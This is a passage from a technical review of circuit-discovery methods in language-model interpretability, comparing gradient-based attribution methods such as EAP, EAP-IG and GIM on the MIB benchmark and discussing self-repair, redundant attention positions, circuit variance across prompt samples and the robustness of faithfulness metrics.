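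The temperature of 2 was chosen using Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and HateXplain, a dataset of hateful posts, so that model's results on those two datasets aren't independent tests. The best temperature varied with the model and dataset, and very high temperatures made the scores worse.

These experiments tested input attribution, which adds up every route from a token to the output, whereas a circuit search has to rank individual edges. A change that improves token scores might improve edge scores by more or less, and the experiments don't show which. Measuring comprehensiveness also involves removing several tokens at once, which rewards a method for giving high scores to tokens that are redundant individually but important together.

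In a test closer to circuit discovery, Edin and colleagues scored the representations at each layer and replaced them with their layer averages. In Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did much better than the other methods in early layers, but EAP-IG was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. Most of GIM's changes affect attention, and they cite evidence that language models use their attention heads mainly in early layers. But this comparison tested all three changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of temperature. They concede that the scores may be more faithful for reasons other than correcting self-repair, because the temperature changes the backward pass in other ways too.

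### One position or several

Zhang and Wang define a component's true effect as the change in the metric when a researcher patches that component alone. Measured against this, the gradient isn't wrong about a redundant position. Returning to the example with two main positions, suppose patching a key lowers its raw score by 8:

| Experiment | True effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the first score | −0.010 | −0.040 |
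| Lower both main scores | −0.958 | −0.079 |
| Start with both lowered and restore the first | +0.948 | +0.124 |

Both numbers in the first row are small. Recomputing the attention weights, as Kramár and colleagues do for a patched key, gives exactly −0.010, so their correction wouldn't raise the position's score either. The result is near zero because of the choice of experiment, as in the earlier example of two inputs that can replace each other.

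Edin and colleagues argue instead that an attribution method should give a high score to both mentions of the city. They use the firing squad example from Judea Pearl's work on causality, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so removing one would not have saved him, but we hold both soldiers responsible.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the standard usage covers causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. Mueller (2024) argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers systematically miss such causes, because activation patching rests on the idea that an effect depends on its cause only if removing the cause would remove the effect.

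The argument doesn't apply to backup components that become active only after a researcher disables something else. Edin and colleagues give the example of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who might later have died of cancer if he hadn't been assassinated, but we wouldn't say that cancer killed him. By this reasoning, both attended mentions deserve credit in the unpatched run, but a dormant backup head does not.

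Backup heads usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% for activation patching to detect. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly between prompts and sometimes overcorrects. Self-repair inside a softmax can be much more complete. In the example, the first position supplies 0.495 of the head's effect, but removing it lowers the effect by only about 0.010 because the other positions make up for 98% of the loss.

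### When a patch changes both positions

The dispute matters less for edges than for individual positions. An EAP edge carries a node's output at every token position, so patching a single edge into a head's keys can change both mentions at once. If the patch lowers both scores by 8, its true effect is −0.958, but the gradient estimate is −0.079. This is a false negative even by Zhang and Wang's definition.

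Patching a query can have the same result, since one query determines all the scores. Recomputing the attention weights gives the right answer for a patched query, but for keys it does so only if the calculation changes all affected positions together.

At temperature 2, the estimate for lowering both scores is −0.50 without the extra factor of ½ and −0.25 with it. Averaging along a path does better. If both scores move evenly from their corrupted to their clean values, five points placed as in EAP-IG give an estimate of −0.93, split equally between the two positions. EAP-IG therefore already comes close to a joint effect without adjusting the softmax when the corrupted prompt changes both positions. The scores won't move quite so evenly in a real model, but comparing the two methods directly on the pairs that Edin and colleagues found would show whether the temperature change adds anything.

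If the corrupted prompt changes only one mention of the city, the joint effect is the wrong quantity to estimate. The model still gets the right answer from the other mention, so a score near zero is correct for this prompt pair. Edin and colleagues concede that estimating a joint effect assumes the perturbation reaches all the interacting scores, and that the joint effect isn't always the right thing to measure.

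Joint interventions also require choosing which positions to change together. If a passage names the city three times, removing any two mentions may do almost nothing. A prompt with 100 attended positions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples for each query in each head. The adjusted gradient avoids this search because it doesn't select a set of positions, so its score doesn't estimate the effect of any particular joint intervention.

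Reversing the direction of patching is another way to find redundant positions. In the last row of the table, restoring either score alone recovers almost the whole effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general rule behind Nanda's logic-gate example. Patching into the clean run can't recover every input in a redundant set (an OR gate), and patching into the corrupted run can't recover every input in a set that is needed together (an AND gate). Both directions recover the third type, called an ADDER gate. The gradient estimate in the last row is still far too small, so reversing the direction only works reliably with real patching or a better approximation.

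Whether a circuit needs both positions depends on whether it is judged by faithfulness or completeness. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness includes every edge into an AND or ADDER gate, but only one edge into each OR gate. A circuit is complete if removing it should break the behaviour, which requires every edge into the OR gates but only one into each AND gate. A method that finds one of two redundant routes can therefore score perfectly on faithfulness, but a method that gives both a score near zero can miss the behaviour entirely. The latter is the case in which self-repair would make a circuit unfaithful.

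A researcher who mainly wants to know why a head attends to the first mention can avoid the cancellation by using that mention's raw attention score as the metric. The raw score is computed before the softmax, so the other mention can't offset a change in it. Mueller did something similar in Pythia-70M, where an earlier circuit contained a feature for continuing sequences but no edges leading into it. Using that feature's activation as the metric produced a circuit that showed how the feature was built up from features for individual numbers and for lists of increasing numbers. The drawback is that such circuits can also include many features that have little to do with the final output, such as some in this circuit that responded to numbers in citations.

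## How the corrected methods rank on a shared benchmark

The corrections are hard to compare because their developers tested them on different models, tasks and circuit sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Methods that correct the gradient do far better than plain EAP on one of the benchmark's two circuit scores, but only slightly better on the other. This difference suggests that the corrections help mainly by getting the signs of edge scores right, and less by recovering edges with scores near zero.

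The benchmark's circuit track uses four tasks:

- IOI;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions (MCQA) whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box that the prompt describes as brown;
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), with separate easy and challenge sets.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if it answers at least 75% of the task's questions correctly, which leaves 11 model-task pairs. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version, so all methods use the same comparisons.

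### CPR and CMD

The benchmark measures faithfulness as before, with the logit difference as the metric, but over a range of circuit sizes. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

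The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It suits researchers looking for the parts that make a model good at a task. For researchers who want to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its failures, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is more suitable. It is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can produce a larger logit difference than the full model. Suppose helpful edges raise the logit difference by 1.5 and harmful edges lower it by 0.5, so the full model's value is 1. If one method's circuits contain all the helpful edges and no harmful ones at every size up to 50%, their faithfulness is 1.5, which gives a CPR of 1.37 and a CMD of 0.37. If another method's circuits contain all the edges of both kinds, their faithfulness is 1, which gives a CPR of 1 and a CMD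 of 0. The first method ranks higher on CPR, although the second describes the model better.

The two metrics also use different circuits. Edin and colleagues explain that CPR ranks edges by their signed scores, which puts edges that appear harmful last, while CMD ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Edin and colleagues compute the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and they add the full model as a tenth point. Under this rule, the circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer have 3% of the total weight, while the three largest points (20%, 50% and 100%) have 85%. The full model contributes 0.25 to CPR, even if a method's circuits all have zero faithfulness. Random edges score between 0.25 and 0.32.

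This weighting makes the benchmark a weak test of some of the errors described in earlier sections. EAP's subject-verb agreement circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges, about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small. If the circuits were perfect at 5% and above, this failure would add only about 0.03 to CMD.

### GIM and EAP-IG

Edin and colleagues ran GIM, their method with modified gradients for attention, normalisation and products, on the benchmark's public test set. The table compares its results with those of methods that Mueller and colleagues had evaluated, all averaged over the 11 pairs. "Over inputs" means blending the embeddings, as Hanna and colleagues do, and "over activations" means blending each node's output, as Marks and colleagues do.

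| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has a higher CPR than EAP-IG on all 11 pairs and takes only about as much compute as plain EAP. The smallest gain is on arithmetic, from 0.99 to 1.09, although Edin and colleagues write that the improvement is particularly pronounced on arithmetic and ARC. The largest gain is on MCQA with Qwen-2.5, from 1.16 to 2.47, but that test set has only 50 prompts.

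GIM and EAP-IG score about equally on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive from negative effects, which matters for CPR but not for a score based on absolute values. They also object that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding harmful components, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. This happens if the harmful edges enter the circuit before the helpful edges they counteract. But the full model contains both, so a circuit with both in the right proportion has a faithfulness of 1 and does well on CMD. GIM's average CPR of 2.13 requires a typical faithfulness of about 2.5 in circuits smaller than the full model, so its signed circuits are far from reproducing the model.

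Plain EAP's CMD of 0.08 is harder to reconcile with the idea that near-zero scores are EAP's main problem. If EAP gave many important edges near-zero scores, its circuits should match the full model much less closely than those of the corrected methods. The difference is small, and most of it comes from IOI on Qwen-2.5. Without that task-model pair, EAP averages 0.068, below EAP-IG over inputs at 0.073 and GIM at 0.079. The false negatives could still make the smallest circuits worse, since those circuits contribute little to CMD.

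When edges are ranked for CPR, a wrong sign can do more harm than a zero. A helpful edge with a score of zero ranks near the middle and may still enter a circuit that keeps half the edges, but one with a negative score is among the last to enter. The errors that produce near-zero scores can also reverse a sign. In the earlier cancellation example, overestimating the indirect effect by 20% instead of 10% would give a score of −0.08, although the true effect is 0.10.

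GIM's high CPR is therefore weak evidence that redundant attention positions are a major source of error. Edin and colleagues ran only the complete method on the benchmark. In their tests on input tokens, the temperature change, which targets redundant positions, made the least difference. Running the three changes separately on MIB would show which improves the signs.

### Exact patching can give a worse circuit

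Mueller and colleagues' baselines include exact edge patching on the three pairs with the smallest models. The table gives CPR, with CMD in brackets:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 (0.75) | 0.28 (0.72) | 0.27 (0.73) |
| EAP | 1.20 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.15) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.85 (0.03) | 1.63 (0.02) | 1.16 (0.08) |
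| Exact patching | 2.30 (0.02) | 1.21 (0.49) | 0.85 (0.36) |
| GIM | 2.24 (0.02) | 2.02 (0.02) | 2.47 (0.10) |

EAP's worst failure is on IOI with Qwen-2.5, where its CPR is slightly below that of random edges. But ranking the same scores by absolute value gives a CMD of 0.15, far better than the 0.72 for random edges. So EAP gives high absolute scores to edges that matter, but probably gives many of them the wrong sign.

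The clean gradient also seems to contain more information than a CPR of 0.26 suggests. Arad and colleagues list a version of EAP that uses the same gradient but measures each activation's change from its average value instead of its corrupted one, which raises the CPR to 0.71. But this version averages only 0.47 over the 11 pairs, about half of EAP's usual score, so it isn't a general remedy.

On GPT-2, exact patching improves CPR from 1.20 to 2.30. On Qwen-2.5, however, it scores 1.21 on IOI, below EAP-IG's 1.63, and only matches plain EAP on MCQA. Its CMD is worse than EAP's on both tasks. Removing the approximation error therefore doesn't by itself produce the best circuit.

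The likely reason is that exact patching scores edges one at a time, but a circuit uses them together. Suppose two edges, P and Q, are redundant, and either is enough for 80% of the behaviour, while a third edge, R, supplies the other 20%. P and Q each get an exact score of 0, and R gets 0.2. The circuit then includes R, but P and Q are tied with every irrelevant edge, so the circuit's faithfulness stays at 0.2 until it happens to include one of them.

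Exact patching measures an edge's effect while all other edges carry clean activations, but in a circuit that keeps 10% of the edges, the other 90% carry corrupted activations. EAP-IG takes most of its gradients on blended prompts, where activations throughout the model are partly corrupted. This may be closer to the conditions inside a circuit, which would explain how EAP-IG, an approximation, can beat exact patching. Sampling noise could also contribute, because exact patching takes so many passes that a researcher may have to run it on fewer prompts.

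Mueller and colleagues also included an InterpBench model, whose true circuit is known. Arad and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve for ranking its edges of 0.73 for EAP, 0.71 for EAP-IG over inputs and 0.81 for EAP-IG over activations. On CPR, by contrast, the version over inputs was clearly ahead. This is only one small model, but recovering known edges tests for false negatives more directly than CPR does, and blending the embeddings didn't help there.

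### The BlackboxNLP shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and described them in papers that share the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. The teams combined existing scores, selected edges differently, or scored whole paths. None proposed a modified gradient like GIM's.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried three kinds of ensemble. The parallel version averages the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. The sequential version starts edge pruning from the EAP-IG scores, then trains a value between 0 and 1 for every edge, adjusting the edges together. The hybrid version averages the edge-pruning scores with the three sets used in the parallel version.

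Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges are selected. Some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so the team rescored the edges on repeated resamples of the training data and dropped those with unstable signs. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value. They replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which optimises the whole selection at once.

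Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored entire paths from the input embeddings to the logits. Their method changes the signal along one path without changing the others, whereas patching an edge affects every path that runs through it.

The organisers evaluated the entries on a private test set, which the teams couldn't see. Arad and colleagues' results table compares the entries with EAP-IG scores that match the published ones for the public set, so some of the apparent gains may come from the change of test set. Mondorf and colleagues give private-set scores for EAP-IG over inputs on three pairs, which allow a fairer comparison of CPR:

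| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Only the hybrid ensemble improved on EAP-IG in all three cases, with an average CPR of 1.83 against 1.59. Both had an average CMD of 0.03. Mondorf and colleagues describe the parallel ensemble's gains as consistent, but its average CPR on this set equals the baseline's because the loss on MCQA cancels the gains on IOI.

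The sequential ensemble gives some further evidence about signs. Edge pruning produces unsigned values, so Mondorf and colleagues had to add signs. For GPT-2 they computed new signs from the gradient with respect to the trained values, and CPR rose by 0.48. For the two Qwen-2.5 tasks their final settings reused the signs from EAP-IG, and CPR hardly changed. With only three cases, the model or the task could equally explain the difference.

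Better edge selection did not improve CPR on these three pairs. Nikankin and colleagues' entry had a higher CPR than the public-set baseline on five of the six other pairs they entered, most clearly on IOI with Llama-3.1 (2.39 against 2.08). On CMD, the entry matched EAP-IG on two of the three pairs with a private-set baseline and did worse on the third, although Arad and colleagues credit it with especially strong CMD scores. In its developers' validation tests, dropping edges with unstable signs gave a worse CMD than integer programming alone in four of six comparisons. An edge whose effect changes sign from prompt to prompt is still part of the model, so a circuit meant to reproduce the model may need it.

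The closest comparison for GIM is with the hybrid ensemble on the public set. GIM's CPR scores on the three pairs are 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47, and the ensemble's are 2.23, 1.83 and 1.22. (Edin and colleagues list the ensemble's second score as 1.88, which is its private-set result.) So GIM does at least as well with a single modified backward pass as an ensemble that needs a thousand training steps.

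Neither the shared task's results nor Edin and colleagues' comparison includes EAP-GP, relevance patching or AtP*. The benchmark's public leaderboard still accepts entries. To do well there, EAP-GP would need to improve large circuits, because raising faithfulness by 0.18 at both 2% and 5% of the edges adds only 0.01 to CPR. Relevance patching closely matched exact patching on several small models, including Qwen2-0.5B, but this does not guarantee a high score, given exact patching's results on Qwen-2.5.

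## Repeating a circuit search and comparing the results

The benchmark averages don't show how much a method's circuit would change if a researcher repeated the search on new prompts from the same task. The circuit usually changes, and its faithfulness may change too. Gradient errors are one possible cause, but the sample of prompts and the design of the faithfulness test would affect the results even if every attribution score were exact.

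### A near-tie at the cut-off

Suppose a model consists of an embedding, two heads A and B, and the logits, and a circuit may keep four of the model's five edges. On every prompt, the route through A carries 0.60 of the behaviour, the route through B carries 0.35, and the direct edge from the embedding to the logits carries 0.05. The gradient estimates are correct for every edge except the one from the embedding to B. On 88% of prompts, that edge leads into a saturated function and scores 0, and on the other 12% it scores the correct 0.35.

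Two researchers each draw 100 prompts. Sample 1 happens to contain 17 prompts without saturation, and sample 2 contains 11:

| Edge | True effect | Estimate, sample 1 | Estimate, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → logits | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| embedding → A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B → logits | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| embedding → B | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| embedding → logits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

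With sample 1, the greedy search keeps the routes through A and B, for a faithfulness of 0.95. With sample 2, a change of 0.02 in one estimate makes the search take the direct edge instead of the edge into B. B then has no input, so pruning removes it, and faithfulness falls to 0.65. The two circuits share two of the five edges that appear in either, so their Jaccard index is 2/5 = 0.40.

Using more prompts would remove the variation but not the error. With samples of 100 prompts, about one search in five would include the edge into B. With 10,000 prompts, the estimate would stay close to its expected value of 0.042, and the search would leave the edge out almost every time. The circuit would then be stable, with a faithfulness of 0.65. Repeating a search can therefore reveal a zero-gradient error only if the gradient vanishes on some prompts and not on others.

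Exact scores can also be nearly tied. If two edges have true effects of 0.051 and 0.049, their ranking under activation patching will change from sample to sample too. But including one edge instead of the other barely affects faithfulness, unless it disconnects another edge. Circuits can therefore overlap poorly and still be about equally faithful.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They used IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, and varied:

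- the sample, by drawing 100 datasets with replacement from the original prompts (bootstrap resampling);
- the dataset, by generating new prompts for the same task;
- the wording, by paraphrasing the IOI and Greater-Than prompts;
- the corruption, by adding random noise of different strengths to the token embeddings;
- the settings, such as the scoring method and the values that replace activations outside the circuit.

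They also computed exact patching effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on individual IOI and Greater-Than prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean effect, while the standard deviation of its EAP scores often exceeded their mean. Saturation on some prompts would produce this difference. In the example above, the true effect of the edge into B never varies, but the standard deviation of its estimates is 2.7 times their mean.

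Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal-to-noise ratio for an edge is often below 1. That is true for a single prompt, but a search averages over many. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean, and a standard deviation half as large gives 1.6%. Errors of this size matter only for edges close to the cut-off.

The next table gives the results of bootstrap resampling with EAP-IG. Overlap is the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The table also gives the standard deviation of this error across circuits.

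| Task | Model | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.05 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
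| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |

The circuits differ a great deal, but their errors vary by only a few percentage points. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.39 share 56% of their edges.

However, many of these circuits are too small to explain much. With EAP-IG, the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had only 7 edges, and its answer differed from the model's on about two-thirds of prompts. The perfect overlap on the agreement task in GPT-2 small comes from a circuit with a single edge. We can't infer from the instability of such circuits how much a faithful circuit with several hundred edges would vary.

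New datasets and paraphrases gave more stable circuits than bootstrap resampling did. Across the five model-task pairs shared by all three tests, average overlap was 0.43 for bootstrap samples, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Sampling noise alone can't easily explain this order, because a new dataset should vary at least as much as a resample of an old one. The average error on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in something else, such as the size of the circuits.

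In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tested five combinations of scoring and averaging that used corrupted activations outside the circuit. On IOI, these produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, some of which shared almost no edges, yet all five had an error of 0.69. The error changed only when they replaced the corrupted activations with averages. One six-edge circuit appeared under two settings, and its error was 0.69 with corrupted activations and 0.82 with averages computed separately for each token position.

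Scoring may still matter despite this result. A circuit with so few edges may barely affect the corrupted model's output, in which case any selection of edges would have the same error.

Varying several settings together on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The edge from the embedding to MLP 0, whose absence probably made EAP's agreement circuits fail, appeared in only 55%. The edge from MLP 0 to MLP 1 appeared in 62%, so at least 7% of the circuits included MLP 0 without its direct input from the embedding.

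### Changing only the scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested whether a better scoring rule makes circuits more stable. Their method, CEAP, uses the same straight path as EAP-IG but multiplies each gradient by the activation's change over that step instead of by its total change:

score = Σₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · ∂M/∂a, with the derivative taken at point k.

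This weighting can correct how two edges are ranked. Suppose the metric is u² + 0.8w, where u = x², w = x, and x moves from 0 to 1. Patching u changes the metric by 1, and patching w changes it by 0.8. With many points, EAP-IG scores them 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses their ranking, while CEAP scores them 1 and 0.8.

Wu and colleagues proved that if the metric is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's exact integral always ranks such edges correctly, while EAP-IG's can rank them incorrectly. In a real model, later layers combine the branches in other ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

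For each of three tasks, the experiments compared circuits found using four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. They covered GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, and analysed each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another as much as or more than EAP-IG's did, and were about equally faithful. So some of the instability comes from the scoring rule, but reducing the instability didn't make the circuits noticeably more faithful in these experiments.

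Wu and colleagues also conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, which would be another reason that changing the template can change the circuit found. On agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. If Wu and colleagues are right, a circuit found on mixed prompts averages several mechanisms, and its composition depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher includes, even if the gradients are accurate.

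This seems to conflict with the high overlap between paraphrased datasets in the earlier study. But that study didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, and datasets that each mix several templates could give similar averages even if individual templates use different circuits.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Some of the variation in results appears even without a new search. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) took published circuits and changed only the faithfulness test. They didn't recompute any edge scores, so gradient errors can't explain the differences in measured faithfulness.

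Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To get this number, they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with average values, and did so separately at each token position. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- **Edges instead of nodes.** Replacing every edge outside the circuit raised the average to nearly 150%, according to the accompanying LessWrong post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. Node patching had left many edges intact that the published circuit doesn't include.
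- **Corrupted activations instead of averages.** This lowered the scores. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- **All token positions.** Applying the circuit without distinguishing positions from one another also lowered the scores.
- **More prompts in the average.** The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the replacement values. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%.
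- **The order of the names.** The score was higher if the repeated name came first in the sentence than if it came second.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4.5 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 2.75 / 3.25 = 85%. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging the ratios gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

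The effect can be even larger on other tasks. Nanda and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues used corrupted activations instead of averages. Averages remove the information about the athlete, which leaves a one-in-three chance of guessing the sport, whereas corrupted activations supply another athlete's sport. This result doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to reproduce the whole behaviour.

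Evaluation can also make a gradient method look worse than it is. Conmy and colleagues tested discovery methods on two tiny Tracr models with known programs. They counted an edge as correct if the model needed it when all other edges carried zeros, but the methods themselves used corrupted activations. In one model, an edge carries only position information, which is the same in both prompts, so corrupted activations preserve information that zeros destroy. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted activations both to define the correct edges and to run the methods, and scored edges instead of nodes, all three methods, including one based on gradients, recovered the circuits perfectly.

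A similar problem affects comparisons between studies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) runs two tests on a core set of edges selected by ACDC. Accuracy is 0.51–0.99 when the test keeps every outgoing edge of any component in the core, but 0.12–0.62 when it keeps only the selected edges. The gap grows from 0.22 in Pythia-70M to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B.

Faithfulness on individual prompts varies even more. Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts with scores above 10,000%. Wu and colleagues attribute extreme scores mainly to division by small numbers. If a circuit's metric is off by 0.08, the relative error is 16% when the full model's metric changes by 0.50 between the two prompts, but 2,000% when it changes by only 0.004. Finding a separate circuit for every prompt didn't remove the extreme scores, so averaging edge scores over prompts isn't the main cause.

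They call this variation largely benign, but small denominators can't explain all of it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's, measured by KL divergence, which involves no such division. The published IOI and docstring circuits still failed to match the model on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

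The circuit with the better faithfulness score is not always the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by replacing between 5% and 75% of a reference circuit. The more faithful circuit sometimes reproduced the behaviour less well on new prompts, even when both tests used activations from other prompts.

### What each experiment holds constant

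These experiments vary different stages of the process:

| Comparison | Edge scores | Search prompts | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues, EAP against exact patching | vary | same | same |
| Wu and colleagues, CEAP against EAP-IG | vary | vary | same |
| Méloux and colleagues, bootstrap | same method | vary | possibly varies |
| Méloux and colleagues, settings | vary | same | varies in some cases |
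| Miller and colleagues | fixed circuit | none | varies |
| EAP-GP against EAP-IG | vary | one set | same |

Hanna and colleagues' comparison gives the clearest evidence that gradient errors can reduce faithfulness on some tasks, because only the scores differed. The bootstrap experiment measures the combined effect of prompt sampling and EAP-IG's response to it. Resampling may have changed the test prompts as well as the circuit, because Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as an average over the dataset.

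A comparison based on one run can't show whether a method is better or its sample was lucky. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much results vary with the choice of test prompts alone. The study kept each circuit fixed and resampled the test prompts 2,000 times in pairs. For the median dataset, the two faithfulness estimates differed by at most 5.6 percentage points in 95% of pairs.

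By that standard, EAP-GP's lead over EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small is large at only three of the seven circuit sizes. This comparison is only a guide, because the standard comes from other datasets. Two methods tested on the same prompts also share some of the sampling error, which makes the estimate of their difference more precise. But resampling only the test prompts leaves out the variation from repeating the search, so the total uncertainty could be larger.

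The missing experiment is a repeated search with exact scores. Méloux and colleagues have computed exact effects on individual prompts for two tasks in GPT-2 small. They could resample these stored scores, build a circuit from each sample, and do the same with EAP scores for the same prompts. They would need new forward passes only to test the circuits, all on one fixed set of prompts. If the circuits from exact scores varied as much in faithfulness as the EAP circuits, prompt sampling would be the main cause of the variation. If they varied much less, most of the variation in the EAP circuits would come from the gradients.

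### Guarantees and practical checks

Some newer methods build repetition into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete a random share of the prompts, run the search, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep an edge only if they can be confident that it appears in more than a share τ of such runs. If p is the probability of deleting each prompt, the decision is guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

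r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the search tolerates one change (r = 1). Tolerating 59 changes at the same τ requires p = 0.99, so with 1,000 prompts, each run would use only about 10 of them.

After choosing the best settings for each task, Anani and colleagues found that certified circuits from EAP-IG on GPT-2 small matched the best accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. The guarantee covers stability but not correctness, so if an edge had a near-zero gradient on every prompt, every run would omit it and the method would certify that it doesn't belong in the circuit.

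*CIRCUS* (2026) also counts how often each edge appears, but across different analysis settings and without a formal guarantee. Other work tests a finished circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised there, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Circuits built into synthetic models met these criteria well, but circuits found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit stays close to the model over a whole region of inputs, but Anani and colleagues note that its exact verification works only for small models.

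The shared-task filter that drops edges with unstable signs uses confidence intervals that are too narrow. It scores each edge on τ bootstrap samples, then divides the standard deviation of those scores by √τ to get the interval. But that standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty of the edge's average score. Suppose an edge has a mean score of 0.01 and a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.04. The 95% interval should be 0.01 ± 0.078, which includes zero, so the edge's sign is uncertain. With 100 bootstrap samples, the filter's interval is 0.01 ± 0.0078, and the edge appears reliably positive. With enough bootstrap samples, almost any edge would pass a test against zero, because the filter's interval keeps shrinking.

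The evidence supports several checks for a circuit found with gradients:

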